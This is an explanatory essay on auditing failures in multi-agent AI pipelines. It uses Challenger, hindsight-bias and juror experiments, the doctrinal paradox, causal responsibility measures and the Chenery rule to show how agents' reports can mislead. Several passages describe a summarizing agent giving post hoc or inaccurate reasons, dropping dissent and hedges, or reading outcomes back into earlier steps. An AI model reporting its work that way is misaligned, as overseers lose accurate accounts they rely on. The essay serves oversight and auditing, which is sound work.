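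If the managers were amoral calculators, more scrupulous people in their jobs would have postponed the launch. But if Vaughan is right, scrupulous people following the same procedures would probably have launched too, and dismissing the managers would have left the danger in place.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam as acceptable. Vaughan's publisher describes this as a similar decision-making process. The similarity supports her explanation, because many of the people involved in 1986 had been replaced. But one repetition doesn't rule out other explanations, and Vaughan worked with the board that investigated Columbia, so the board's agreement with her was not independent.

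Critics accept much of the history but dispute the emphasis. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan uses culture to explain what power explains better. In his reading, engineers said no and their superiors got the answer changed. Another objection is that a cause spread over a whole institution leaves nobody accountable. Vaughan can answer that blame is a separate question, since a mechanism doesn't by itself excuse anyone. Her theory is also hard to test. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as saying that "the explanation lies in the complexity" of what happened, and notes that the book is 575 pages long. Few readers can check such an argument, and no single change could show it to be wrong.

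Her archival work seriously weakens the claim that the managers broke NASA's rules. It is less conclusive about why particular people gave way on one evening, because pressure and procedure pushed in the same direction and their effects are hard to separate using the documents.

### Knowing how it ended

Everyone who wrote about Challenger knew that it had exploded. Baruch Fischhoff's paper *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) reported experiments on how such knowledge affects judgment. In one, 100 students read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group was not told how the war ended. The other four groups were each told a different outcome, so three of them were told a false one. All the students then estimated, from the facts in the passage, how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

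| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome looked more likely to the students who believed it had happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in a third he asked them to predict how other students who did not know it would answer. Neither instruction removed the effect. The students were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them, so they could not correct for it.

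Later studies have replicated the finding many times, though often with a smaller effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 review of 122 studies found a small average effect. Even a small effect on each judgment can matter in an inquiry, because its members judge hundreds of details knowing the outcome.

The temperature data from earlier shuttle flights show how hard it can be to separate hindsight from fair criticism. O-ring damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so the damaged flights alone reveal no clear pattern. The Commission also counted the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of twenty at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol had these figures before the launch, so it is fair to say that somebody should have compared them. The teleconference was about the effect of cold on the joints, which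 strengthens the criticism. Nobody in the teleconference made the comparison, but they had one evening, while the Commission had months and knew that a joint had failed.

An agent that writes its report at the end of a run is in a similar position to the students in Fischhoff's experiments. It normally has the outcome in its input, and nobody has asked it what the earlier messages made likely before the outcome was known. The experiments don't show, however, that language models make the same error as the students.

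### Evidence in story order

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied why some versions of a case persuade jurors. In their theory, called explanation-based decision making, jurors first construct a narrative that explains the facts they have heard, then choose the verdict that fits it best. Constructing the narrative is difficult because jurors learn about events in what OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) calls "somewhat haphazard order". For example, one witness saw the start of a fight, the next examined the body, and a third knew the defendant years before.

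Pennington and Hastie tested the theory in 1988 with 130 students, who listened to a summary of a murder trial. A man had stabbed another in a fight, and the defense was that he had acted to protect himself. Everyone heard the same evidence. For each side, the experimenters arranged it either in *story order*, following the events, or in *witness order*, as the witnesses had given it in court. The percentages are the shares of students who found the defendant guilty of murder:

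| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped a side most when the other side didn't have it. When only the prosecution's evidence came in story order, 78% chose murder, compared with 31% when only the defense's did. The order of the evidence alone produced this difference of 47 percentage points. When both sides used the same order, the results were close, at 59% and 63%.

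The students decided alone, from a recording, while real jurors deliberate and hear far more, so the percentages don't predict verdicts in court. But the comparison applies directly to an agent's report. The report presents the stated cause as a story, in order, while the evidence for any other cause is scattered through the trace among tool calls and error messages. A reader who compares the report with the trace is like a juror who has heard only one side's evidence in story order.

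The experiment also limits what we can conclude from Garfinkel. Rearranging the evidence should not have changed so many verdicts if people always chose an outcome first and justified it afterwards. A better reading is that people build a story as they go, the story influences the verdict, and the official reasons come last.

### Finding what the model looks for

Investigators also bring expectations about what counts as a cause. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Each manual contained an *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which accidents result from chains of causes combined with hidden weaknesses. The manuals focused mainly on people, technology, organization and information.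 The causes an investigation finds then reflect the model, and each becomes a specific problem to fix.

The study doesn't show how often a different model would have changed a real investigation's result, because it examined manuals and nobody gave the same accident to two teams with different ones. The history of Challenger is at least consistent with the claim. Those who looked for misconduct found calculating managers. Social psychologists applied Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which members of a close group put harmony first, and found its symptoms. That explanation dominated until 1996, according to Astronomy magazine. Then a sociologist of organizations found an organizational process. Weick's phrase for the general problem was "Believing is seeing", according to Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*.

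Investigators' assumptions about what went wrong influence what they look for, but good records can still lead them to a different conclusion. Vaughan, for example, expected misconduct but changed her mind when the documents did not support it. A reviewing agent told to identify which agent failed also starts with an assumption, that one of them did, and it can't report otherwise if its form has no option for "none of them".

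### What inquiries are for

An inquiry can't publish every version it has heard. Families want to know what happened, courts and insurers need findings, and other platforms have to keep operating. *Struggling to make sense* (2021) describes inquiries and internal reviews as holding individuals to account and making recommendations. Both tasks require someone to decide between the versions. Cullen made 106 recommendations, which a list of possible explanations could not have supported.

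But a report can include several perspectives and still be useful. *Post-Inquiry Sensemaking* examines how organizations decide what a bushfire inquiry's findings mean for them after the inquiry ends. It concludes that having several frames, or ways of seeing the events, improves sensemaking. An inquiry can recommend one course of action and still record which other explanations it considered and why it rejected them.

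Some inquiries also get the cause right despite strong opposition. In April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and police blamed drunken fans. Lord Justice Taylor's interim report, published less than four months later, found that the main reason was the failure of police control. In 2012 an independent panel established that police had substantially amended 164 statements and removed or altered comments unfavorable to the force in 116 of them. A new inquest in 2016 concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Taylor's account is as orderly as any other official story, but it deserves belief because other evidence supported it, including evidence the police had tried to suppress.

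The Challenger report presents two kinds of finding with equal confidence. Wreckage, photographs and laboratory tests supported its account of the O-rings, and any of them could have contradicted it. Its account of the managers relied more on testimony and on how the commissioners understood NASA's vocabulary.

### Signs in an agent's report

An account can show any of the signs below and still be right about what caused the events. Taylor, for example, was right to single out one police blunder. Auditors can use the signs to decide where to look.

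- *One turning point.* The report traces the whole outcome to a single moment, as popular versions of Challenger do with the teleconference. In the refund pipeline, this might be a sentence saying that the request failed when the second checking agent found the seller not at fault. The shortened complaint, the missing record and the default rule have disappeared behind that moment.

- *Missing alternatives.* The report gives a cause but mentions no other that the writer considered and rejected. The purchasing report named supplier A's delivery warning and never raised the question of price.

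- *Dissent left out.* Every agent in the report appears to agree, or one voice summarizes a disagreement that readers can't see for themselves. Hedges may have gone too, so that one agent's "probably late" has become "late".

- *The outcome read back into earlier steps.* Words such as "already", "clearly" and "warning sign" describe messages that nobody treated as important when they arrived. If an early agent noted that a tracking number looked odd, and the report calls this the first sign of fraud, the writer has used knowledge that the early agent did not have.

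## Find out whether any one agent settled the outcome

A pipeline can refuse a refund for no shared reason, because agents can oppose the refund for different reasons and the other agents can disagree with all of them. An auditor should therefore first check whether one reason or one agent could explain the refusal. In a small pipeline, this takes one table and some arithmetic.

### Six judgments and one refusal

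Suppose the three checking agents in the refund pipeline reached the following judgments about one parcel.

| | Was the parcel late? | Was the seller at fault? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Refund |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Each checker applied the marketplace's rule correctly, recommending a refund only if it had answered yes to both questions. The counting script then tallied two refusals and one refund, so the pipeline refused the refund. Yet two of the three checkers found that the parcel was late, and two of the three found that the seller was at fault.

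The summarizing agent has to give the customer a reason. If it writes that the parcel was not late, it reports a finding that only checker 3 made and the majority rejected. If it writes that the seller was not at fault, it reports a finding that only checker 2 made and the majority rejected. Giving both reasons is worse, because no checker found both that the parcel was on time and that the seller was not at fault. All three letters would read well, and an auditor who searched the trace for a matching sentence would find one each time.

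A true letter would say that two of the three checks went against the customer, on different grounds. The customer might well ask whether the parcel was late. The pipeline produced no answer to that, because the script counted recommendations and nothing combined the findings behind them.

### The doctrinal paradox

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) described this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the *doctrinal paradox*. In their standard example, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract, and the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge answers yes to both questions, another answers yes only to the first, and the third answers yes only to the second. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on the case as a whole, but loses if they vote on each question and apply the law to the majority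 answers.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out in *The Many as One* that the two ways of voting usually give the same result. When they don't, the court's choice between them settles the case.

Even when a vote is unanimous, there may be no single reason for it that a majority shares. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against, although two of the three accept each condition. If the refund rule had three conditions, all three checkers could recommend refusal in the same way, and only one of them would hold any single ground given in the letter.

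### Why a better voting rule doesn't remove it

An engineer might hope to avoid the paradox with a cleverer way of counting. List and Pettit proved that there is a limit to what any such method can do. Their theorem concerns two or more agents who judge a set of connected propositions, including at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". Each agent's judgments are *complete* (it accepts each proposition or its denial), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). A rule for combining them takes everyone's judgments and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit ask the rule to meet three conditions:

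- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which agent holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

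The refund case shows why for three agents, and List and Pettit's proof covers groups of any size. The propositions "the parcel was late", "the seller was at fault" and "the conditions for a refund are not both met" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity means that it doesn't matter what the proposition says, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because completeness then requires the group to accept that both conditions are met, which implies the first two propositions it rejected.

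Groups can still reach decisions by relaxing one of the theorem's conditions. Majority voting works if the agents' views are similar enough, for example if a single order of the agents puts all the supporters of each proposition at one end. No order of the three checkers does this. A group can also abandon anonymity and adopt one member's judgments, as a pipeline does when its orchestrator makes the final decision. Or it can abandon systematicity by voting on some propositions and deriving the rest. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is a demanding condition, so the theorem is not an argument against voting in general.

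The refund pipeline gives up completeness by reaching a judgment on the refund but not on lateness or fault. This is workable, but the summarizing agent causes a problem when it fills in the missing findings.

### Counting grounds or counting recommendations

List and Pettit call a group's approach *premise-driven* when it votes on the grounds and derives the conclusion, and *conclusion-driven* when it votes only on the conclusion. The refund pipeline is conclusion-driven. If its script had counted the agents' judgments on the grounds instead, the customer would have received the money.

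The choice has predictable effects across many cases. Suppose each checker answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When a refund is due, counting grounds grants it in about 80% of cases. Counting recommendations grants it in about 70%, because a checker must answer both questions correctly to recommend the refund. When one of the two conditions fails, the pipeline correctly refuses about 91% of the time if it counts grounds and 93% if it counts recommendations. Counting recommendations therefore favors the marketplace and its sellers a little. The gap shrinks if the checkers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may, and disappears if they always agree.

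Which method is right depends partly on whether the group is voting on a preference or on a judgment, such as whether a parcel was late. In *The Many as One*, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. One thinks the ribs are better but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. Nobody would overrule her on the grounds that most of the group cares about food and most prefers the ribs. Kornhauser and Sager say that people have the final say over preferences like these, whereas a judgment must be held to an external standard.

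Philip Pettit argues for counting grounds, because a group may impose a decision on its members only by relying on propositions that it has adopted and that they could contest. A customer who wants to appeal similarly needs a ground to contest. But Kornhauser and Sager hold that neither method is always superior. They suggest that judges discuss whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and similar questions, then take a "metavote" on which method to use. The legal scholar John Rogers had found that US justices overwhelmingly vote for whatever follows from their own reasoning, so this proposal surprised him. He was also surprised by a stronger one from David Post and Steven Salop, which would require a judge to vote against their own view of a case if most colleagues reject an essential step in it.

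An auditor needs to know which method the marketplace promised its customers and whether anyone chose the one in the script, but doesn't need to resolve the dispute. If the published terms say that customers get a refund when the parcel was late and the seller was at fault, a script that counts recommendations may not follow those terms. Auditors should check this before working out who would have won, because it is easy to prefer the method that gives the result they like.

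### But-for causes, degrees and shares

Although no single ground explains the refusal, a single agent might still have caused it. A *but-for cause* is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. The test is to change that event, keep everything else fixed and see whether the outcome changes. If either checker 2 or checker 3 alone had recommended a refund, the count would have been two to one in the customer's favor, so both of their recommendations are but-for causes of the refusal. They are also a *joint cause*, since neither would have produced the refusal without the other. Checker 1 recommended a refund and did not contribute to the refusal.

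The test needs only arithmetic here because the script only counts. If later agents had read and reacted to the recommendations, an auditor would have to re-run the pipeline to learn what a change would have done.

The but-for test gives a yes or a no. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in 2004, which Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use in a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots. An event's *degree of responsibility* is

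1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event became a but-for cause. Checkers 2 and 3 are but-for causes already, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Had all three checkers recommended refusal, one of the others would have had to switch before any single recommendation made the difference. Then k would be 1, and each checker's degree would be one half.

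The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages each checker's credit for the outcome over every possible order of the checkers. For each order, the calculation starts from an imaginary count in which every checker recommends a refund, then puts in the real recommendations one at a time. The checker whose recommendation turns the result into a refusal gets the credit. Three checkers can come in six orders. Checker 3 completes the majority in the three orders where checker 2 comes earlier, and checker 2 completes it in the other three, so each has a share of one half and checker 1 has zero.

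| Recommendations to refuse | Degree of responsibility of each refusing checker | Shapley share of each refusing checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close one agent came to being decisive, and a second agent that was just as necessary does not lower it. Degrees need not add up to 1, as Du and Chen note, and in the refund case they add up to 2. Shapley shares divide one outcome among everyone who contributed, so they always add up to the whole.

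Confusing them leads to bad repairs. A manager who reads that checker 2 had a share of one half may conclude that correcting it would have removed half the problem, when correcting it would have reversed the refusal. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes a simulated payment system in which a merchant lost $28 on an order because a settlement message went missing and a bank feed delivered its messages out of order. Neither fault could cause the loss alone, so repairing either one would have prevented all of it. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each fault. Checkers 2 and 3 combined in the same way to produce the refusal.

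The same example shows how much the result depends on the list of candidates. Sharma also applied a method that could change only the agent's own steps. It attributed the whole $28 to the agent's decision not to ship the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the money had arrived. Across 545 planted failures, this method attributed every failure caused by faulty messages to the agent, because its model included no other possible cause. Sharma's agents were fixed procedures, not language models, but the limitation would also apply to language models because it comes from the list of candidates.

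In the refund case, the list should include the counting script. If the script had counted grounds, the customer would have received a refund even with all six judgments unchanged, so the script is a but-for cause too. Adding it leaves the degrees of checkers 2 and 3 at 1 but reduces their Shapley shares from one half to one third, because three things had to coincide. A Shapley share therefore means little unless the auditor says who and what was on the list, and what each would have done instead.

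### Where the but-for test gives the wrong answer

When all three checkers recommend refusal, changing any one of them still leaves a majority against the refund. A tester who changes them one at a time will conclude that none of them caused the refusal. Philosophers and lawyers call this *overdetermination*. In 70 of Sharma's planted failures, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing faults one at a time never identified the cause, but searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it every time. In Sharma's data without planted failures, such cases made up only 5.6% of the episodes with message-related losses, but those data came from one simulator. They could be much more common in pipelines that run the same model several times and take the majority answer.

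*Preemption* occurs when one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose a fraud filter blocks a customer's request before the checkers' recommendations are counted, and the checkers would have refused it anyway. Under the but-for test, the filter isn't a cause, because the request would have been refused without it, even though the filter is what blocked it. Du and Chen handle this by first identifying which commands actually affected the outcome. The checkers' recommendations didn't, so they are excluded before any grading starts.

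An *omission* is harder to see because it leaves no message in the trace. For example, a verifier may have failed to compare the letter with the checkers' findings when it was supposed to. The list of things that no agent did is endless, so Du and Chen count a missing action as a possible cause only if somebody had registered a duty to take it. An auditor needs a similar list of duties, written before the incident.

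### What "the decisive step" assumes

Most tools for finding the cause of a failed run don't account for these complications. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, finds that most attribution methods assume one cause and one effect, and concludes that this is not enough for real failures. Most of the failures in Du and Chen's own test pipeline were joint.

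The usual target is the *decisive step*, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction, on its own, would have turned failure into success. If such a step exists, the agent that took it is responsible.

Suppose the customer should have received the refund. The collection then contains the recommendations of checkers 2 and 3, which worked at the same time. A reviewing agent that applies the definition will name whichever checker finished first, so it will name checker 2 on one day and checker 3 on another, for reasons unrelated to the refund. If all three checkers wrongly recommend refusal, the collection is empty and there is no decisive step for any reviewing agent to find.

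Researchers have filled these gaps in several ways. *StepFinder* (2026) justifies choosing the earliest candidate by citing Occam's razor and the way errors cascade. That is sensible in a chain, where a late mistake often follows from an early one, but agents working in parallel don't form a chain. For failures that no single correction would repair, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps when failure is a matter of degree, such as dollars lost. But a refusal is all or nothing, so when all three checkers refuse, correcting only one of them doesn't reduce the failure at all.

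When several repairs would each have worked, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies principles fixed in advance to distinguish the step that introduced an error from later steps that carried it out or passed it on. These principles are reasonable conventions about responsibility, but a verdict that depends on them is partly a matter of convention, so auditors should tell readers which principle they applied. *Auditable Agents* (2026) instead recommends that, when agents produce an outcome jointly, the auditor recover the network of agents involved and not just one line of delegation.

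### Three experts and 289 failed runs

If failures had obvious single causes, experts who read the same trace should agree on them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this with MP-Bench, a collection of 289 logs from 121 pipelines working on general assistant tasks. People had designed the pipelines by hand in 169 of the logs, which averaged 33 steps. Software had assembled the pipelines in the other 120, which averaged eight steps.

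In and colleagues recruited three specialists through the freelance site Upwork, after interviews and trial tasks. Each had at least five years' experience in AI. Working separately, they read all the logs, marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. This took them about 346 hours altogether. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run should look like.

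All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked. Two experts marked a further 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed at rates of up to about 60%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different ideas of a correct strategy. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first marks the step where they started writing code, while one who accepts starting with code looks for a later mistake.

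In and colleagues conclude that looking for a single cause is a mistake, because a failure can have several valid attributions. Their data support a weaker conclusion, since two experts may mark different steps for several reasons. The failure may have had two causes, as in the refund case. The experts may agree completely about what led to what but disagree about what an agent ought to have done. Or one of them may be wrong. MP-Bench doesn't show which explanation applies, because nobody corrected the marked steps and reran the pipelines. And because the researchers withheld guidance, some of the disagreement reflects standards that a company could have written down.

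Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the rules that the agents were supposed to follow. The finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Their system therefore reports separately which duties an agent had, whether it broke them, whether that made a difference and what harm resulted. Breaking a rule and causing the outcome can each happen without the other.

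An auditor with two conflicting verdicts can likewise ask each reviewer what the agent should have done at the marked step, whether doing it would have changed the outcome, and which rule the agent broke. If each correction would have changed the outcome on its own, the failure has at least two but-for causes and both verdicts are incomplete. If the reviewers agree about the effects of both corrections but cite different rules, their dispute is about standards, and the pipeline's owner has to settle it. If they disagree about the effects, only a test can show who is right.

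Adding more reviewers doesn't remove the need to ask these questions. In and colleagues also had language models read the logs several times, and ranked the steps by how often the models marked them. The best model's ranking scored 0.44 on the hand-designed pipelines, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking and a random order scores 0.13. Combining models from different companies raised the score to about 0.5. These scores measure agreement with three people's opinions. A step that everyone marks is a good place to start looking, but it may have made no difference to the outcome.

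### When the cause is spread over every step

In the refund case, an auditor can still name the two recommendations that mattered. In other cases, there may be no decisive step because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this *diffuse causation* in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

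Suppose ten agents each estimate one part of a purchase that will cost $920, and each adds a $12 safety margin. The total is $1,040, so a script with a $1,000 limit rejects the purchase. Removing one margin still leaves $1,028. At least four agents would have had to leave out their margins for the purchase to be approved. Each margin's degree of responsibility is therefore one quarter, and its Shapley share is one tenth. An account that blames any one agent alone would be causally false. The ten margins together caused the rejection, and telling the agents not to add margins would prevent another.

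Reid and colleagues distinguish diffuse causation from two failures that look like it from outside: an incomplete record, and a complete record so complicated that nobody has found the step that mattered. Better records and more work can fix both. An auditor should therefore conclude that causation was diffuse only after showing that no single change would have altered the outcome, as the sums above do for the purchase.

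An agent identified as a cause of the outcome may still have been unable to prevent it. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did. In one of their examples, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both decline, neither is responsible in this sense, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. Jiang and Naumov call this a *responsibility gap*.

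The refund pipeline has the same gap. Checker 2's recommendation was a but-for cause of the refusal, but checker 2 could not have guaranteed a refund, because the other two checkers might both have been about to recommend refusal. The same was true of checker 3. Voting in turn, with earlier votes visible, could have changed this. If checker 1 had voted first, checkers 2 and 3 could each have secured the refund by recommending it. If checker 1 had voted last, none of the three could have.

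Redesigning the vote has limits. Jiang and Naumov report a result by Braham and van Hees for groups that face the doctrinal paradox. If a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap and never makes different members responsible for different aspects of the outcome, one member must be a dictator. A marketplace could make its orchestrator the dictator, but it would lose the benefit of three independent checks. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment which people will answer for the pipeline's results, such as the system's owner or whoever approves its use. Accountability then doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards.

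## Secure a record that the explaining agent did not write

The auditor of the refund case could identify the recommendations that mattered because the pipeline had stored all six judgments. If it had stored only the letter to the customer, the auditor would have had to ask an agent why the pipeline refused, and the agent would have written a *post hoc reason*, which is one that someone first gives after the decision it supposedly explains. Such a reason can be correct, but a reader can't tell from the reason itself. US courts have dealt with post hoc reasons from government agencies for more than eighty years, and their rule is a useful model for companies that run pipelines.

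### The rule against post hoc reasons

The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had limited what a company's managers could gain from its reorganization, citing principles from earlier court decisions. The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission might have been able to justify the order on other grounds, but the Court called that immaterial, because a court must judge an order on the grounds the record shows the agency acted on. The Court added that agencies need not justify themselves in any particular manner.

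In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an official's own later reasons. In September 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a program that let people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. Her only stated reason was that the program was unlawful. Three courts found flaws in her explanation, and nine months after the decision her successor wrote a memorandum that added new reasons, including a preference for leaving the matter to Congress. The Court refused to consider them. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule restricts only what lawyers may argue, but the majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

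The majority gave practical grounds for the rule. People can respond to a decision in time only if they know the reasons for it, and they can trust those reasons more if nobody devised them for a lawsuit. Critics also don't have to answer reasons that keep changing. A customer who appeals a refusal has the same interests. If the letter says that the seller was not at fault, and the customer proves otherwise, but the marketplace then replies that the parcel was on time anyway, the customer is no closer to a refund.

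Under this rule, an agency can still reach the same result again. After losing in 1943, the Commission reconsidered the case and, as the Supreme Court put it in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order. A marketplace could likewise refuse a refund a second time on a new ground, as long as it dates the new decision and doesn't present the new ground as the reason for the old one.

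Courts also do not apply the rule to everyone. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that they regularly uphold legislation and lower-court judgments on grounds that the legislators or judges never gave. A post hoc reason may show that a decision is defensible without showing why it was made. An auditor who wants to know why the pipeline refused the refund needs evidence from the time of the refusal.

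Evidence from the time can also mislead, as the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows. The Secretary of Commerce said he had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. He gave this reason when he acted, not afterwards. But more than 12,000 pages of internal material disclosed in the lawsuit showed that he had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but set out to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff then looked for a department that would request the data, and contributed heavily to the Department of Justice's letter requesting it. The Court concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back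 to the Commerce Department.

A dated reason therefore shows only what somebody was willing to write at the time. The internal record exposed the false reason because it showed what officials had done, and in what order. Justice Thomas warned in dissent that such inquiries could become "an endless morass", and the majority agreed that courts should rarely review so much internal material. That objection is weaker for a pipeline, because software can store the material as the run proceeds and nobody has to question officials under oath. The company must still protect the customer data in such a record.

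### What to store at each handoff

Ordinary software should write the record, so that the record doesn't depend on any agent's description of its own work. The natural place to record is the program that turns a model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, which Reid and colleagues call the *harness*. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement to build TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A small program between the agents and their language models copied every request and response without changing the agents.

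At each handoff, the software should store the following:

| Item | What it lets an auditor check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, including instructions | What the agent could have used | The complaint as the checking agents received it: "parcel arrived late" |
| Full output | What the agent passed on | Checker 2's two judgments as well as its recommendation |
| Tool calls, results and errors | Which facts the agent looked up | The courier's record, and no request for the seller's |
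| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same agent | The exact model that ran that day |
| Default rules and thresholds | What happened when information was missing | "Treat the seller as not at fault unless the file shows fault" |
| Rejected options, and the step that rejected them | Whether a choice was still open | A script removed supplier A because of its price |
| Messages the agent says it relied on | Whether its later account is the same | Checker 3 cites the courier's record |

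The last item is the agent's own statement, and the record should label it as such. It is still worth collecting at the handoff, before the run's outcome is known. If the pipeline's letter later gives a different basis for the decision, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate.

Scripts need the same treatment as agents, as the purchasing example showed. The company should also keep the code and instructions in force on the day of the decision, because developers may have changed them since.

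Chen and colleagues measured how much the fuller record helps. Experts had labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of the 220 runs. A reviewing agent then searched the trace to identify both. In some tests it lacked the inputs, in others the metadata (the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design), and in others both.

| What the reviewing agent could read | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
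|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither, so outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Even with the complete trace, the reviewing agent named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct as a ratio. The reviewing agent also had the correct answer to the task, and without it found the right step in only 26% of runs. The labels are experts' judgments. In the first round, when the experts worked independently, their agreement scored 0.72 on which agent to name and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

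It may be impossible to find the cause of a failure without the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in Who&When, an older collection that contains only what the agents wrote. They concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the step responsible for at least 21% of these failures.

The record should also contain the dated list of duties that an auditor needs to judge omissions. The TraceElephant labels depend on such duties. If an agent makes a mistake that a later verifier was supposed to catch, the experts assign the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed it.

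### When a summary replaces the history

Agents on long tasks lose parts of their own history. When the history outgrows the model's context window, many systems replace it with a model-written summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent then has no other account of what it did before that point, and the next compaction summarizes that summary along with whatever has happened since.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how compaction changes what an agent does next. At 590 compaction points in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, they let the agent continue with either its latest messages in full or the new summary. They ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. At the first action, agents with the summary produced 10.8 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations than agents with the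 full messages. The agents with the summary also repeated earlier tool calls more often, especially from the second action on, which suggests that they were looking up facts they had already found.

In another test, Min and colleagues sampled an agent's next action many times and compared the results with those of an agent that had the full history. A distance of 0 means that the two agents chose each action at the same rate, and 1 means that their choices never overlapped. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the latest messages word for word, 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed those messages, and 0.289 when the messages were missing. By this measure, summarizing the messages preserved about 40% of the reduction in distance that came from including them word for word.

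*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) used one benchmark, and the same model acted and wrote the summaries. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the study did not measure whether the restored runs matched the originals. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), by the same group, covered 197 compactions in 82 runs, with nine continuations for each version of the history. Of the 197 compactions, 151 lengthened the remaining work, though only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven compactions lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

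In the runs that failed, 43 of 67 compactions made no difference to the chance of success, and in the runs that succeeded, 27 of 130 reduced it. So an auditor who finds a compaction shortly before a failure can't assume that the compaction caused it.

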